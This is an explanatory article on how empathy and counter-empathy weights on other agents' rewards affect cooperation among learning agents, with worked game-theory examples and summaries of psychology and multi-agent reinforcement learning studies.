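# Empathy and counter-empathy as mechanisms for cooperation among learning agents

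## What empathy and counter-empathy mean for a learning agent

A learning agent is a program that acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more of it. When several such agents share an environment, each one usually learns from its own reward alone. Some researchers have built agents whose learning signal also contains the rewards of others, multiplied by a weight. A positive weight models empathy: the agent's utility, the quantity that it tries to maximise, rises when another agent does well. A negative weight models counter-empathy, and utility then falls when another agent gains and rises when it loses. With λ for the weight and a single partner, the utility is

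own reward + λ × partner's reward.

The two words come from psychology, where they describe feelings, and a single number does not capture everything that psychologists mean by them.

### Four responses to another's fortune

*Their pain gives us pleasure* (Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues, 2014) defines empathy as a feeling that another person's emotion causes and that matches it. Counter-empathy is a feeling of the opposite sign. Both are reactions to what happens to someone else, whereas changes in one's own fortune are plain reward or loss. If another person's luck improves, an onlooker may share the joy (empathy) or feel envy (counter-empathy). If it worsens, the onlooker may feel pity (empathy) or gloat (counter-empathy).

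Psychologists often use German words for the two forms of counter-empathy, *Schadenfreude* for pleasure at another's misfortune and *Glückschmerz* for pain at another's good luck. Cikara and colleagues distinguish Glückschmerz, a brief reaction to an event, from envy, a lasting attitude towards a particular person. *Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy* (Chen and Wang, 2019) uses the terms envy and gloating. Its Adaptive Empathetic Learner sets λ by comparing recent rewards. When an agent reacts to each reward as it arrives, its response is arguably closer to Glückschmerz than to envy.

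Usage also differs on how hostile a reaction must be to count as counter-empathy. *Establishing a counter-empathy processing model* (Jie, Fan and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to any reaction that doesn't match the other person's state, and distinguishes a strong form from a weak one in which sympathy only fades. In terms of λ, the weak form is a positive weight that has shrunk towards zero, and the strong form is a weight that has become negative. In models of learning agents, only the strong form counts as counter-empathy.

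Cikara and colleagues' definition counts a reaction as empathy only if the other person's fortune has no material consequences for the onlooker. *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns* shows why this condition matters. Its participants played a game with an android while sensors recorded their facial muscle activity. In the competitive rounds, the android's smile meant that the participant had lost, and participants frowned at it. They were reacting to their own loss, though the frowns could be mistaken for envy. Similarly, a learning agent may harm a rival only because doing so increases its own reward, which is easy to mistake for a negative λ.

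### What rivalry does to sympathy

Cikara and colleagues used invented teams to test whether competition alone can produce counter-empathy, without a history of dislike. They gave 320 people recruited online a short personality questionnaire and randomly assigned them to the Eagles or the Rattlers. Each participant read that their own team had completed 82 tasks and the other team 84. In the competitive version, only the first team to reach 100 would win extra money. In the cooperative version, both teams would win once they reached 200 together. In the independent version, each team could earn its own bonus by reaching 100.

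Participants then read about 16 small events unrelated to the contest, such as someone eating a really good sandwich or sitting in gum on a park bench. Half the events were lucky and half unlucky, and each happened to a named member of one of the two teams. After each story, participants used two sliders to rate how bad and how good it made them feel. The table gives the gap between reactions to the two teams, in standard deviations. The first two columns show how much more empathy the home team received, and the last two show how much more counter-empathy the other team received.

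| Relation between the teams | Feeling bad at bad luck | Feeling good at good luck | Schadenfreude | Glückschmerz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Independent | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Cooperating | 0.12 (n.s.) | 0.20 | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Rivalry widened all four gaps, and cooperation nearly closed them. However, some of the difference between rows may come from which participants were excluded. Cikara and colleagues excluded 118 people for wrong answers to check questions, and 74 of these had misreported how the two teams were related. Only two of the 74 came from the competitive version, and almost all the others believed they were competing when they were not. The lower two rows therefore include only people who had accepted that there was no rivalry.

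People also still felt sympathy for their rivals. On sliders from 0 to 1, the average for feeling bad about a rival's misfortune stayed above 0.4, and the average for feeling good about it stayed below 0.4. People felt both at once, but a single λ can represent only the balance of the two, which on these averages still favored sympathy. It is fair to conclude that competition produces some counter-empathy, but too strong to say that it turns empathy into its opposite.

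A second experiment, with 48 participants, added people who belonged to neither team. Participants reacted to these outsiders about as they did to team-mates, and showed less empathy only toward rivals. Competition seems to have lowered the weight people put on rivals without raising the weight they put on team-mates. In two further experiments, participants learned midway that their team had pulled ahead, 97 to 92, or had won outright, 100 to 92. The gap in empathy between team-mates and rivals did not change, so the end of the contest did not reset these weights, at least within the few minutes of an online study.

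The result has appeared in more than one group of participants. *(Not) part of the team*, a South African experiment with teams called Eagles and Leopards, also found more Schadenfreude at the other team's pain and distress and more Glückschmerz at its good luck. Cikara and colleagues cite earlier studies, including Lanzetta and Englis (1989), in which competition undermined empathy between individuals. Unfair conduct can have a similar effect. Jie and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which men watched a person who had acted unfairly receive pain. Activity increased in brain areas associated with reward, and the increase was larger in men who stated a stronger desire for revenge.

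### Knowing and caring

To check whether participants simply thought that rivals minded their misfortunes less, Cikara and colleagues ran the competitive version again with 57 people. This time they asked how an event made the person in the story feel, instead of how it made the participant feel. The difference between teams disappeared. People attributed the same feelings to rivals as to team-mates but responded to those feelings differently.

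An agent can know how another fares without caring about it, but knowing and caring are not wholly independent. *Cooperative and Competitive Contextual Effects on Social Cognitive and Empathic Neural Responses* found that participants were better at working out the other player's state of mind when cooperating than when competing. For an artificial agent, however, a designer can separate the two completely. Knowing means observing or estimating another agent's reward, or predicting what it will do. Caring is the weight λ. An agent with perfect knowledge and λ = 0 will use what it knows for its own benefit.

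### Reward, learning and equilibrium

A Q-learner, the standard learning agent in this field, keeps an estimate Q(a) of how much reward each action a brings. After each action it moves the estimate a little towards the reward r that it has just received:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a)),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. If the estimate is 2, the reward 5 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.3. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then tries another at random. In a world that changes as the agent moves through it, the rule also adds the estimated value of the situation to which the action leads.

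In this rule, r need not be the agent's own payoff. Chen and Wang divide the feedback into a sensation, which comes from the environment, and an internal reward, which the agent computes from that sensation. Empathy changes how the agent computes the internal reward. The agent behaves differently under the same learning rule because r now includes λ times another agent's payoff.

Game theory describes where such learning might settle. A best response is the action that brings an agent the highest reward, given what the others do. At a Nash equilibrium, every agent is playing a best response to the rest, so none can gain by changing its action alone. This makes the equilibrium stable, but Chen and Wang point out that an algorithm can converge on an equilibrium even though some other outcome would be better for everybody.

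### Three games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. In the version in DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Staying silent counts as cooperating, and testifying counts as defecting. Researchers usually replace the years with points. The first number in each cell of the table below is the agent's own payoff.

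| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more, which is positive for every p, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

Two Q-learners that start by choosing at random, each cooperating with probability p = 1/2, average 2.25 points a round. Defecting brings each of them 3 points on average and cooperating 1.5, so both learn to defect more often. As p falls, the advantage of defecting shrinks from 1.5 points towards 1, but defecting remains the better choice for each learner. They end up with 1 point each per round, less than they got by choosing at random, even though both learned correctly from their rewards.

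Better knowledge of the partner does not by itself prevent this. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of agent over 100 rounds, with 25 runs for each pairing. The first was purely self-interested. The second also inferred its partner's dispositions from past moves, but gave no weight to the partner's payoff. The third, the empathic agent, made the same inferences but weighted its partner's payoff at 60 percent and its own at 40. Pairs of the first or second kind never cooperated, while pairs of empathic agents cooperated in 95 percent of rounds. Against a self-interested partner, however, the empathic agent kept cooperating and earned about 5 points a round less than the partner did. These agents choose by computing expected payoffs one round ahead, so the experiment isolates the effect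 of the objective and does not show how a Q-learner would come to cooperate.

An agent can still cooperate when its partner responds to what it does. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent that weighted its partner's payoff at 30 percent with tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. The agent cooperated 47 percent of the time when it looked one round ahead and 95 percent when it looked two rounds ahead, because it could then foresee that its partner would return its cooperation. A Q-learner that keeps no record of past moves cannot discover that its partner reciprocates.

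In the stag hunt, the difficulty is trust. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each, a hare 3, and a failed solo attempt at the stag 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since neither hunter would gain by switching to hare, but so is both hunting hare. The stag is the better choice only if the partner joins with probability above 3/4. Learners that start by choosing at random get 2 on average from the stag and 3 from the hare, so they are likely to settle for hares.

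In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a share of, say, 10 points, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A self-interested responder takes any positive offer, so a self-interested proposer who foresees this offers 1 and keeps 9. Chen and Wang list the game alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma as a case where equilibrium play has disappointing results, but here the problem is inequality rather than wasted points. Counter-empathy can help. If the responder puts weight λ on the proposer's points, accepting is worth 1 + 9λ and refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses when λ is below −1/9. A proposer who expects this has to offer more. Inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards, can produce the same refusal.

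A sequential social dilemma spreads such a conflict over many steps in a simulated world, so agents must learn how to cooperate or defect as well as which to do. In DeepMind's example, Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. Trained agents fired it more when apples were scarce.

In all these games, the trouble is that a self-interested agent's reward includes what it loses by cooperating but not what its partner gains. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows this most clearly. An agent that cooperates gives up 2 points if its partner cooperates and 1 point if its partner defects, while its partner gains 3 points in the first case and 4 in the second. A self-interested learner therefore ends up defecting, however well it learns. A positive λ adds the partner's gain to the agent's reward. The remaining questions are how large λ has to be and what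 happens to an agent with a positive λ when its partner doesn't have one.

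## A fixed weight on another agent's reward

The simplest empathic agent has a weight that never changes. A designer chooses λ before training starts, and from then on the agent maximises

U = own reward + λ × other's reward,

whoever the other agent is and however it behaves. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states two assumptions behind a model of this kind: the agents know each other's rewards, and an agent's level of altruism does not depend on whom it meets. Both simplify the mathematics. The second also leaves the agent open to exploitation.

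### Other ways to write the same preference

Many papers use a share weight w instead of λ:

U = (1 − w) × own reward + w × other's reward.

Dividing the first formula by 1 + λ gives the second, with w = λ/(1 + λ). The division doesn't change the agent's preferences as long as λ is above −1. Equal weight on both rewards corresponds to λ = 1 and w = 0.5. If all the weight is on the partner's reward, w = 1, which no finite λ can produce.

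Social psychologists call the same trait social value orientation. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) represents it with a separate weight on each agent's reward. Since only the ratio of the weights affects what the agent prefers, researchers often express the pair as an angle θ whose tangent is λ. The angle is 0 degrees for a selfish agent, 45 for one that values both rewards equally, 90 for one that cares only about its partner's reward, and negative for a spiteful one. Angles beyond 90 degrees describe an agent that wants its partner to gain and itself to lose.

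The overall size of the weights matters only if the agent chooses with some randomness. Albarracin and colleagues gave their agents a precision β, which sets how reliably an agent picks the action with the higher utility. Doubling both weights had the same effect as doubling β. An agent with λ = 1 in the first formula therefore chooses more consistently than one with w = 0.5 in the second, although both rank actions the same way.

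Doubling only the partner's rewards has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ means little until the designer has put both agents' rewards on a common scale.

### How large the weight must be

If the partner defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating gives the agent 0 and the partner 5, for a weighted total of 5λ. Defecting gives each of them 1, for a total of 1 + λ. Cooperating is therefore better once λ exceeds 1/4 (w = 0.2). If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives a total of 3 + 3λ and defecting gives 5, so cooperating is better only once λ exceeds 2/3 (w = 0.4).

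It takes less empathy to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because doing so costs the agent less and brings the partner more. For a partner that cooperates with probability p, the advantage of cooperating in share form is

5w − 1 − p.

Below w = 0.2 this is negative for every p, and the agent always defects. Above w = 0.4 it is positive for every p, and the agent always cooperates. Between the two values, the agent prefers to do the opposite of what it expects its partner to do.

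Two agents with w = 0.3 therefore have no stable way of cooperating with each other. In each of the two stable outcomes, one agent always cooperates and gets 0 points a round, while the other always defects and gets 5, so one exploits the other even though they are equally empathic. There is also an equilibrium in which each cooperates half the time, but it is unstable, because if one begins to cooperate less, the other has more reason to cooperate, which gives the first more reason to defect.

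The order of the two thresholds depends on the payoffs. Albarracin and colleagues simulated the first three games in the table, and the last is an invented example. Each row lists the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating against a defector, in that order.

| Payoffs | λ needed against a defector | λ needed against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
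| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 8, 5, 1, 0 | 1/7 | 3/5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3.5, 3, 2, 0 | 4/3 | 1/6 |

In the last game, an agent with λ = 1/2 cooperates with a partner it expects to cooperate and defects against one it expects to defect. If it predicts its partner well, it therefore acts as if it were reciprocating. No fixed weight produces this behavior in the first three games, because any weight large enough to sustain mutual cooperation also makes the agent cooperate with a defector.

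### What the agents did

Albarracin and colleagues posted their experiments in February 2026 and revised them in August. They used active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy. Here an action's expected free energy is its expected payoff plus a bonus for what it would teach the agent about its partner, with the sign of the total reversed. Their paper calls the share weight λ, but the figures below use w.

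Each agent could also learn about its partner. It kept several possible partner profiles, which differed in their bias towards cooperation, tendency to reciprocate, consistency and empathy weight. After every move, the agent gave more credence to the profiles that had predicted it. With this learning switched off, the agent used a simpler prediction based on past moves.

The table shows how often both agents cooperated when they had the same weight. Each pair played 100 rounds, and each setting had 20 runs. The last column comes from the threshold formula instead of a simulation. It assumes β = 4, as in Albarracin and colleagues' mathematical analysis, and that each agent correctly expects its partner to cooperate as often as it does. The probability p of cooperating then satisfies p = 1/(1 + e^(−4(5w − 1 − p))), and both agents cooperate in a fraction p² of the rounds.

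| w | With learning | Without learning | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.015 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 | 0.530 | 0.285 | 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The formula comes close to the results with learning, especially when w is 0.4 or higher. The payoffs, the weight and some randomness in choosing therefore seem nearly enough to explain those results, without most of the machinery of active inference. Albarracin and colleagues expect any architecture that separates predicting a partner from valuing its outcomes to behave similarly. The randomness also explains why cooperation rises gradually as the weight increases instead of jumping at a threshold.

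Learning made the largest difference at w = 0.3 and w = 0.4, probably because it corrected an overestimate of how often the partner cooperates. In Albarracin and colleagues' analysis of agents without learning, the prediction rule predicts that the partner will cooperate between 88 and 99.8 percent of the time. An agent with w = 0.3 defects when it expects this much cooperation. Once it learns that its partner cooperates less often, it has more reason to cooperate.

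Two other results fit this explanation. When an agent with w = 0.2 faced a partner with w = 0.7, they cooperated mutually in 49 percent of rounds in one analysis and 1.8 percent in another. The formula gives 50 percent if the agent expects defection and 1.8 percent if it expects cooperation, so the two analyses may differ in what the agent expected. In a separate test using a simplified prediction rule, pairs with w = 0.3 cooperated in 78 percent of rounds under the standard payoffs and in 99 percent under the payoffs 8, 5, 1 and 0. A bigger temptation to defect can raise cooperation because an agent that expects its partner to defect also counts the 8 points the partner would gain if the agent cooperated.

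In the earlier comparison of three kinds of agent, learning produced no cooperation between agents without empathy. Even against a partner with w = 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation by at most 6 percentage points, and that largest gain occurred when the agent's own weight was 0.4.

Albarracin and colleagues also describe how pairs with w = 0.7 quickly returned to cooperation after an accidental defection, and compare this to apology and forgiveness. The comparison is generous, because at that weight cooperating is the better action whatever the partner does. The agent doesn't have to forgive its partner to keep cooperating, and would have done so even if the defection had been deliberate.

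### Planning further ahead

Planning further ahead helped a great deal against tit-for-tat, as described above, but it slightly reduced mutual cooperation between two empathic agents. When one agent planned up to three rounds ahead and its partner considered only the current round, mutual cooperation fell from 0.195 to 0.141 at w = 0.3 and from 0.529 to 0.461 at w = 0.4. It hardly changed at w = 0.5 and above.

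The difference lies in how the partner responds. After 60 rounds with tit-for-tat, the agent's model predicted that cooperating now would raise the partner's chance of cooperating next time by about 99 percentage points. For the other fixed strategies tested, the predicted increase was at most 8 points. The empathic agents also barely reacted to each other's last move, so a planner had little to gain in later rounds from cooperating now. Planning makes an agent more sensitive to the future it predicts, but when its partner puts a fixed weight on its reward, the agent has little reason to expect that future to depend on its own conduct.

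### How a fixed weight invites exploitation

When the two weights differ, the agent with the lower weight earns more, and the gap grows with the difference. In the previous section, an agent with w = 0.6 fell about 5 points a round behind a selfish partner, which is the largest gap possible with these payoffs.

Better information does not protect the empathic agent. In a further test, Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent whose w was 0.6 with a partner that always defected. The agent predicted the partner's moves almost perfectly, with a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability forecast) of 0.001, but it still cooperated. Over 100 rounds it earned nothing, while the partner earned 5 points a round.

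Cooperating with a defector was the better choice under the agent's own utility function, because it was worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 and defecting was worth only 1. It also raised the two agents' combined reward from 2 to 5 points a round, so anyone who judges such agents by total reward would count the exploited pair as an improvement on mutual defection. Objecting to the exploitation requires a concern for the agent itself, for fairness, or for what happens when selfish agents can seek out generous ones.

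Albarracin and colleagues suggest making the weight depend on the partner's apparent disposition, so that an agent can withdraw concern from exploiters, but they did not test this. They also note that payoff gaps of this size would put empathic agents at a disadvantage under selection.

### Spite and trust in the stag hunt

A negative weight hardly changes behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a selfish agent already defects and a negative λ only widens the advantage of defecting. Albarracin and colleagues confirmed this with two kinds of spiteful pair. In one, each agent put a weight of 0.6 on its own payoff and −0.4 on its partner's. In the other, each agent cared only about its partner's loss. Both kinds defected in every round, and selfish pairs defected together in 99.9 percent of rounds, so an observer could not tell spiteful agents from selfish ones by this game alone.

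In the stag hunt, selfish agents can cooperate in equilibrium, but enough spite removes that equilibrium. With the payoffs from the previous section (4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, 0 for a failed solo attempt), two hunters that share a stag each have a utility of 4 + 4λ. A hunter that switches to hare has a utility of 3, because it gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. When λ is below −1/4, switching gives the higher utility, so joint stag hunting is no longer an equilibrium. Joint hare hunting remains one, because a hunter that abandons it loses 3 points without changing what its partner gets.

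A milder degree of spite already does damage, because it raises the confidence that a hunter needs. The stag is the better choice if the partner joins with probability above

p* = 3/(4(1 + λ)) = 3(1 − w)/4.

The threshold p* is 75 percent for a selfish hunter. It rises to 83 percent at λ = −0.1 and to 100 percent at λ = −1/4. Empathy lowers it to 50 percent at λ = 1/2 and to 37.5 percent at λ = 1.

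Some designers make agents spiteful on purpose. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking*, multiplied each agent's own reward by 1 − α and subtracted α times the average reward of the others to make agents more competitive. With two agents, this is equivalent to λ = −α/(1 − α), and any α above 0.2 would rule out joint stag hunting in the example above. Such a weight does no harm in a contest where one agent's gain is another's loss, but an agent that keeps it in a game where both could gain by cooperating could lose that benefit.

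### One empathic hunter

The formula for p* comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer's 2017 paper *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. They asked whether a designer who controls only one of two learners should make it care about the other's reward, even if the designer only wants a high payoff for their own learner.

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's model, each agent holds a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt the stag, chooses the best response to that belief, and updates it after seeing what the partner did. If both beliefs start above p*, both agents hunt the stag, and seeing each other do so makes them more confident. If both start below p*, the agents settle on hunting the hare. The set of starting beliefs that lead to the stag is called its basin of attraction, and they proved that this basin grows as either agent puts more weight on the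 other's reward.

Suppose both agents start out 50 percent confident that the other will hunt the stag, and that one is selfish while the other has w = 0.5. The empathic agent hunts the stag because it needs only 37.5 percent confidence, while the selfish agent needs 75 percent and hunts a hare. The selfish agent then grows more confident as it sees its partner hunt the stag, and the empathic agent grows less so. Which belief crosses its threshold first depends on how quickly each agent learns. The empathic agent earns nothing in the meantime, but if its partner switches to the stag, both earn 4 instead of 3 from then on.

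A single empathic agent can do well in the stag hunt because the best response to a partner that cooperates is to cooperate. It can't do as well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish learner that discovers an empathic partner has no such reason to cooperate.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea with policy gradient, a learning method that shifts the probabilities of actions directly towards those that earn more. In a stag hunt between two agents, making one of them weight both rewards equally worked almost as well as making both do so. The agents still missed the stag in some runs, and the advantage weakened as the game grew more complicated:

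- With five agents, each playing against its neighbours in a network, an empathic agent at the centre of a star had a large influence. When everyone was connected to everyone else, one empathic agent achieved little.
- In the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and pay for it, and everyone's return depends on the lowest effort in the group. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were empathic. If the others are making little effort, one player's extra effort helps nobody, so a weight on their rewards gives that player no reason to try.
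- In a grid world where plants are worth 1 point when young and 2 points to both players when mature, one empathic agent helped its pair learn to wait. In another where a stag chases the nearest player, it helped little. The agents rarely stepped on the stag together by chance, and even the empathic one learned to run away.

They also advised against values of w above 0.5. Up to that point, an agent sacrifices its own reward only when its partner gains more than it loses, but above it the agent may accept a loss larger than its partner's gain. They added that when an agent has little influence on what others earn, adding others' rewards to its own makes the signal noisier and slows learning.

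### What later work added

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, calculated how rarely selfish agents learn to hunt the stag together. In their version of the stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 4, and hunting the stag alone brings a loss. A hare is worth 3 if the partner hunts the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If the loss is 5, agents trained by policy gradient from a random start learn to hunt the stag together with a probability of at most 27 percent. If the loss is 100, the limit is about 2 percent.

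By Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula, a selfish hunter in that last case needs 99 percent confidence. A hunter with w = 0.5 needs only 48.5 percent, because it also counts the 100 points that its partner would lose by hunting alone.

This advantage did not carry over fully to longer games. In Monster-Hunt, two players on a small grid earn 5 each for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone, and can eat apples worth 2. Tang and colleagues' method trains many pairs under randomly altered rewards, picks the pair that does best in the original game, and trains it further on the original rewards. It found a strategy with a significantly higher payoff than pairs that shared their rewards did. One alteration that worked rewarded only joint catches. This removed the apple reward and the penalty, both of which remain when players share rewards, so the players had no reason to avoid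 the monster and could learn to hunt it together.

Their method also suggests that a designer can use empathy temporarily to establish cooperation. In a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, where players grow by eating smaller cells, Tang and colleagues found cooperative pairs by training them on a fully shared reward. When they then switched each player back to its own reward, the pairs kept cooperating about as often and earned slightly more, 4.3 instead of 3.8. This can work where cooperation is an equilibrium for selfish players, but not in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where players would have no reason to cooperate once the weight was removed.

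In a variant of the game without a penalty for losing mass, full sharing led the smaller player to stop hunting and wait in a corner for the larger one to eat it. Both players received the average of their two rewards, so the smaller one lost no reward by dying as long as its partner gained. The best results in this variant came from pairs that had first trained on their own rewards, with no bonus for eating each other. Tang and colleagues ran only three repetitions of each experiment, so small differences between their scores are unreliable.

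### Larger groups

With more than two agents, a designer has to decide how to divide each agent's concern among the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share s of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. They looked for the largest s at which agents still learned to cooperate fully. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this limit is 60 percent by the thresholds above.

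Two of the simulated worlds Willis and colleagues used, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, held seven agents each. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly as agents pick them, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only while an agent keeps a river clean. The researchers first trained selfish agents until their behavior stabilized, then lowered s step by step.

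| Game | Share an agent can keep | Equivalent λ towards each of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

The weight an agent places on any one other agent's reward is within the range that mattered in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But because the agent gives this weight to each of six others, it keeps less than a third of its own reward. In Commons Harvest, the group's average total rose abruptly from 295 when agents kept 33 percent to 540 when they kept 29 percent.

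These limits are deliberately strict, since the agents had to unlearn selfish habits. Agents that had previously trained only on their own also learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s, though more slowly. Both limits come from five runs per setting. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), an earlier study of games that fit into a payoff table, found that players can sometimes keep more of their reward if the shares they give differ between partners. In one three-player dilemma, every player could keep at least 3/4 of its reward instead of 3/5.

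Sharing did not help in a third world with five agents, Externality Mushrooms, where some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them and others reward the whole group. Willis and colleagues concluded that this was not a social dilemma, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the group's mushrooms. Selfish agents learned this when they trained first alone and then in gradually larger groups, which left sharing little to improve. Selfish agents that started in a full group ate almost only the mushrooms that rewarded themselves, and failed to learn that this was against their own interests.

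In Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. Its only reward was the share that the others passed to it. Unlike an exchange of rewards, an empathy weight changes what an agent wants without giving it any reward. With the same λ and no exchange, the cleaner would have done the same work for no reward of its own. Its utility would also have been the same whether the other six divided the apples evenly or one of them took them all.

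## Envy and guilt as responses to unequal rewards

A fixed λ stays the same whether the partner is ahead or behind. Under inequity aversion, the weight depends on who has more. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, gave this idea its standard form in economics. If x is the agent's own reward and y its partner's, the utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

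The agent's reward is reduced by the envy weight α for each point it is behind the other agent, or by the guilt weight β for each point it is ahead, so only one penalty can apply at a time. In a larger group, the agent compares itself with each of the others and averages the penalties. Inequality among the others does not affect the result.

### A weight that changes sign

An agent that is behind has a utility of (1 + α)x − αy, and one that is ahead has (1 − β)x + βy. Both expressions have the share form from the previous section, with w = −α towards a richer partner and w = β towards a poorer one. Inequity aversion is therefore an empathy weight that changes sign when the agent overtakes its partner.

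| | Share weight w | Empathy weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is ahead | −α | −α/(1 + α) |
| Partner is behind | β | β/(1 − β) |

λ stays above −1 however large α becomes, so an envious agent never gives up a whole point to lower a richer partner's reward by a point or less. With α = 4, the highest value that Fehr and Schmidt use, it will give up 1 point to lower the partner's reward by 1.25. With β = 0.5, λ is 1, and an agent that is ahead is indifferent between keeping a point and giving it to its partner. Fehr and Schmidt require β to be below 1, because at β = 1 an agent would discard a point just to reduce its lead. They also assume that α is at least as large as β, since people usually mind being behind more than being ahead.

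An agent that is behind gains utility when its richer partner loses. An agent would need a negative β to gloat over a partner that is worse off. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people have a negative β, but leave them out because such people would have almost no effect on the equilibria of the games considered. Spite, a constant negative weight on the partner's reward, corresponds to a positive α and a β of −α.

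### Refusing a low offer

Suppose the proposer in the Ultimatum Game offers a share s of the total. Refusing is worth 0, and accepting less than half is worth s − α(1 − 2s), so the responder refuses any share below

α/(1 + 2α).

At α = 1 the threshold is one third. It approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it. Fehr and Schmidt chose the following mix of people by hand, to match the results of earlier experiments:

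| α | Lowest acceptable share | Assumed proportion of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 30% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 30% |
| 4 | 4/9 | 10% |

A selfish proposer who meets a stranger from this population does best by offering one third. Nine responders in ten accept that offer, so the proposer expects 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 of the total. Offering 4/9 would bring 0.56 for certain, and offering 1/4 would bring an expected 0.45. The envious responders thus raise the offer that the others receive, including those who would have accepted anything.

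Envy and spite cannot be distinguished from a refusal alone, because a spiteful responder with a constant λ of −α/(1 + α) has exactly the same threshold as an envious one. The difference appears when the same agent makes the offer, since a spiteful proposer offers as little as it can, while an inequity-averse one with β above 0.5 offers half.

Envy also has no effect on the outcome if the agent can't act on it. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in which nine proposers competed for one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. In all four countries where it was run, competition drove the winning offer up to the whole sum within about six rounds. A proposer who offered less would only have let another win, and the result would have been just as unequal.

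### Guilt makes cooperation possible, envy makes it fragile

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, inequity aversion changes the agent's utility only when the players act differently, as the table shows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | −5α |
| **Agent defects** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the payoff from cooperating, 3, is at least the payoff from defecting, 5 − 5β, so the guilt weight β must be at least 0.4. A fixed share weight w has the same threshold against a cooperator. But against a defector, the inequity-averse agent always does better by defecting, because cooperating yields −5α, which is never above 0. A guilt weight of 0.6 does not let a defector exploit the agent, as a fixed w of 0.6 does, because guilt applies only when the agent is ahead.

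The price of this protection is that mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. With enough guilt, the Prisoner's Dilemma turns into a stag hunt. For β above 0.4, cooperating pays only if the partner cooperates with a probability of at least

p* = (1 + 5α)/(5α + 5β − 1).

With β = 0.6, the required trust is 50 percent at α = 0, about 78 percent at α = 0.5 and 95 percent at α = 4. Envy raises the required trust because it makes being exploited worse. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least β, an agent with β = 0.6 needs at least 80 percent. Two learners that start by choosing at random would then probably learn to defect, even though both would prefer to cooperate with a cooperator.

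One guilty player isn't enough to produce cooperation when both choose at the same time. A selfish partner defects whatever the other player does, so the guilty player defects as well. But if the selfish player moves first, a guilty second player will copy the first move. The selfish player then earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously.

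### What changes when agents can punish

Fehr and Schmidt reviewed experiments in which people could contribute to a fund that benefited the whole group. In the final round, 73 percent of 1,042 participants contributed nothing. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, where participants could pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80 percent contributed everything in the final round.

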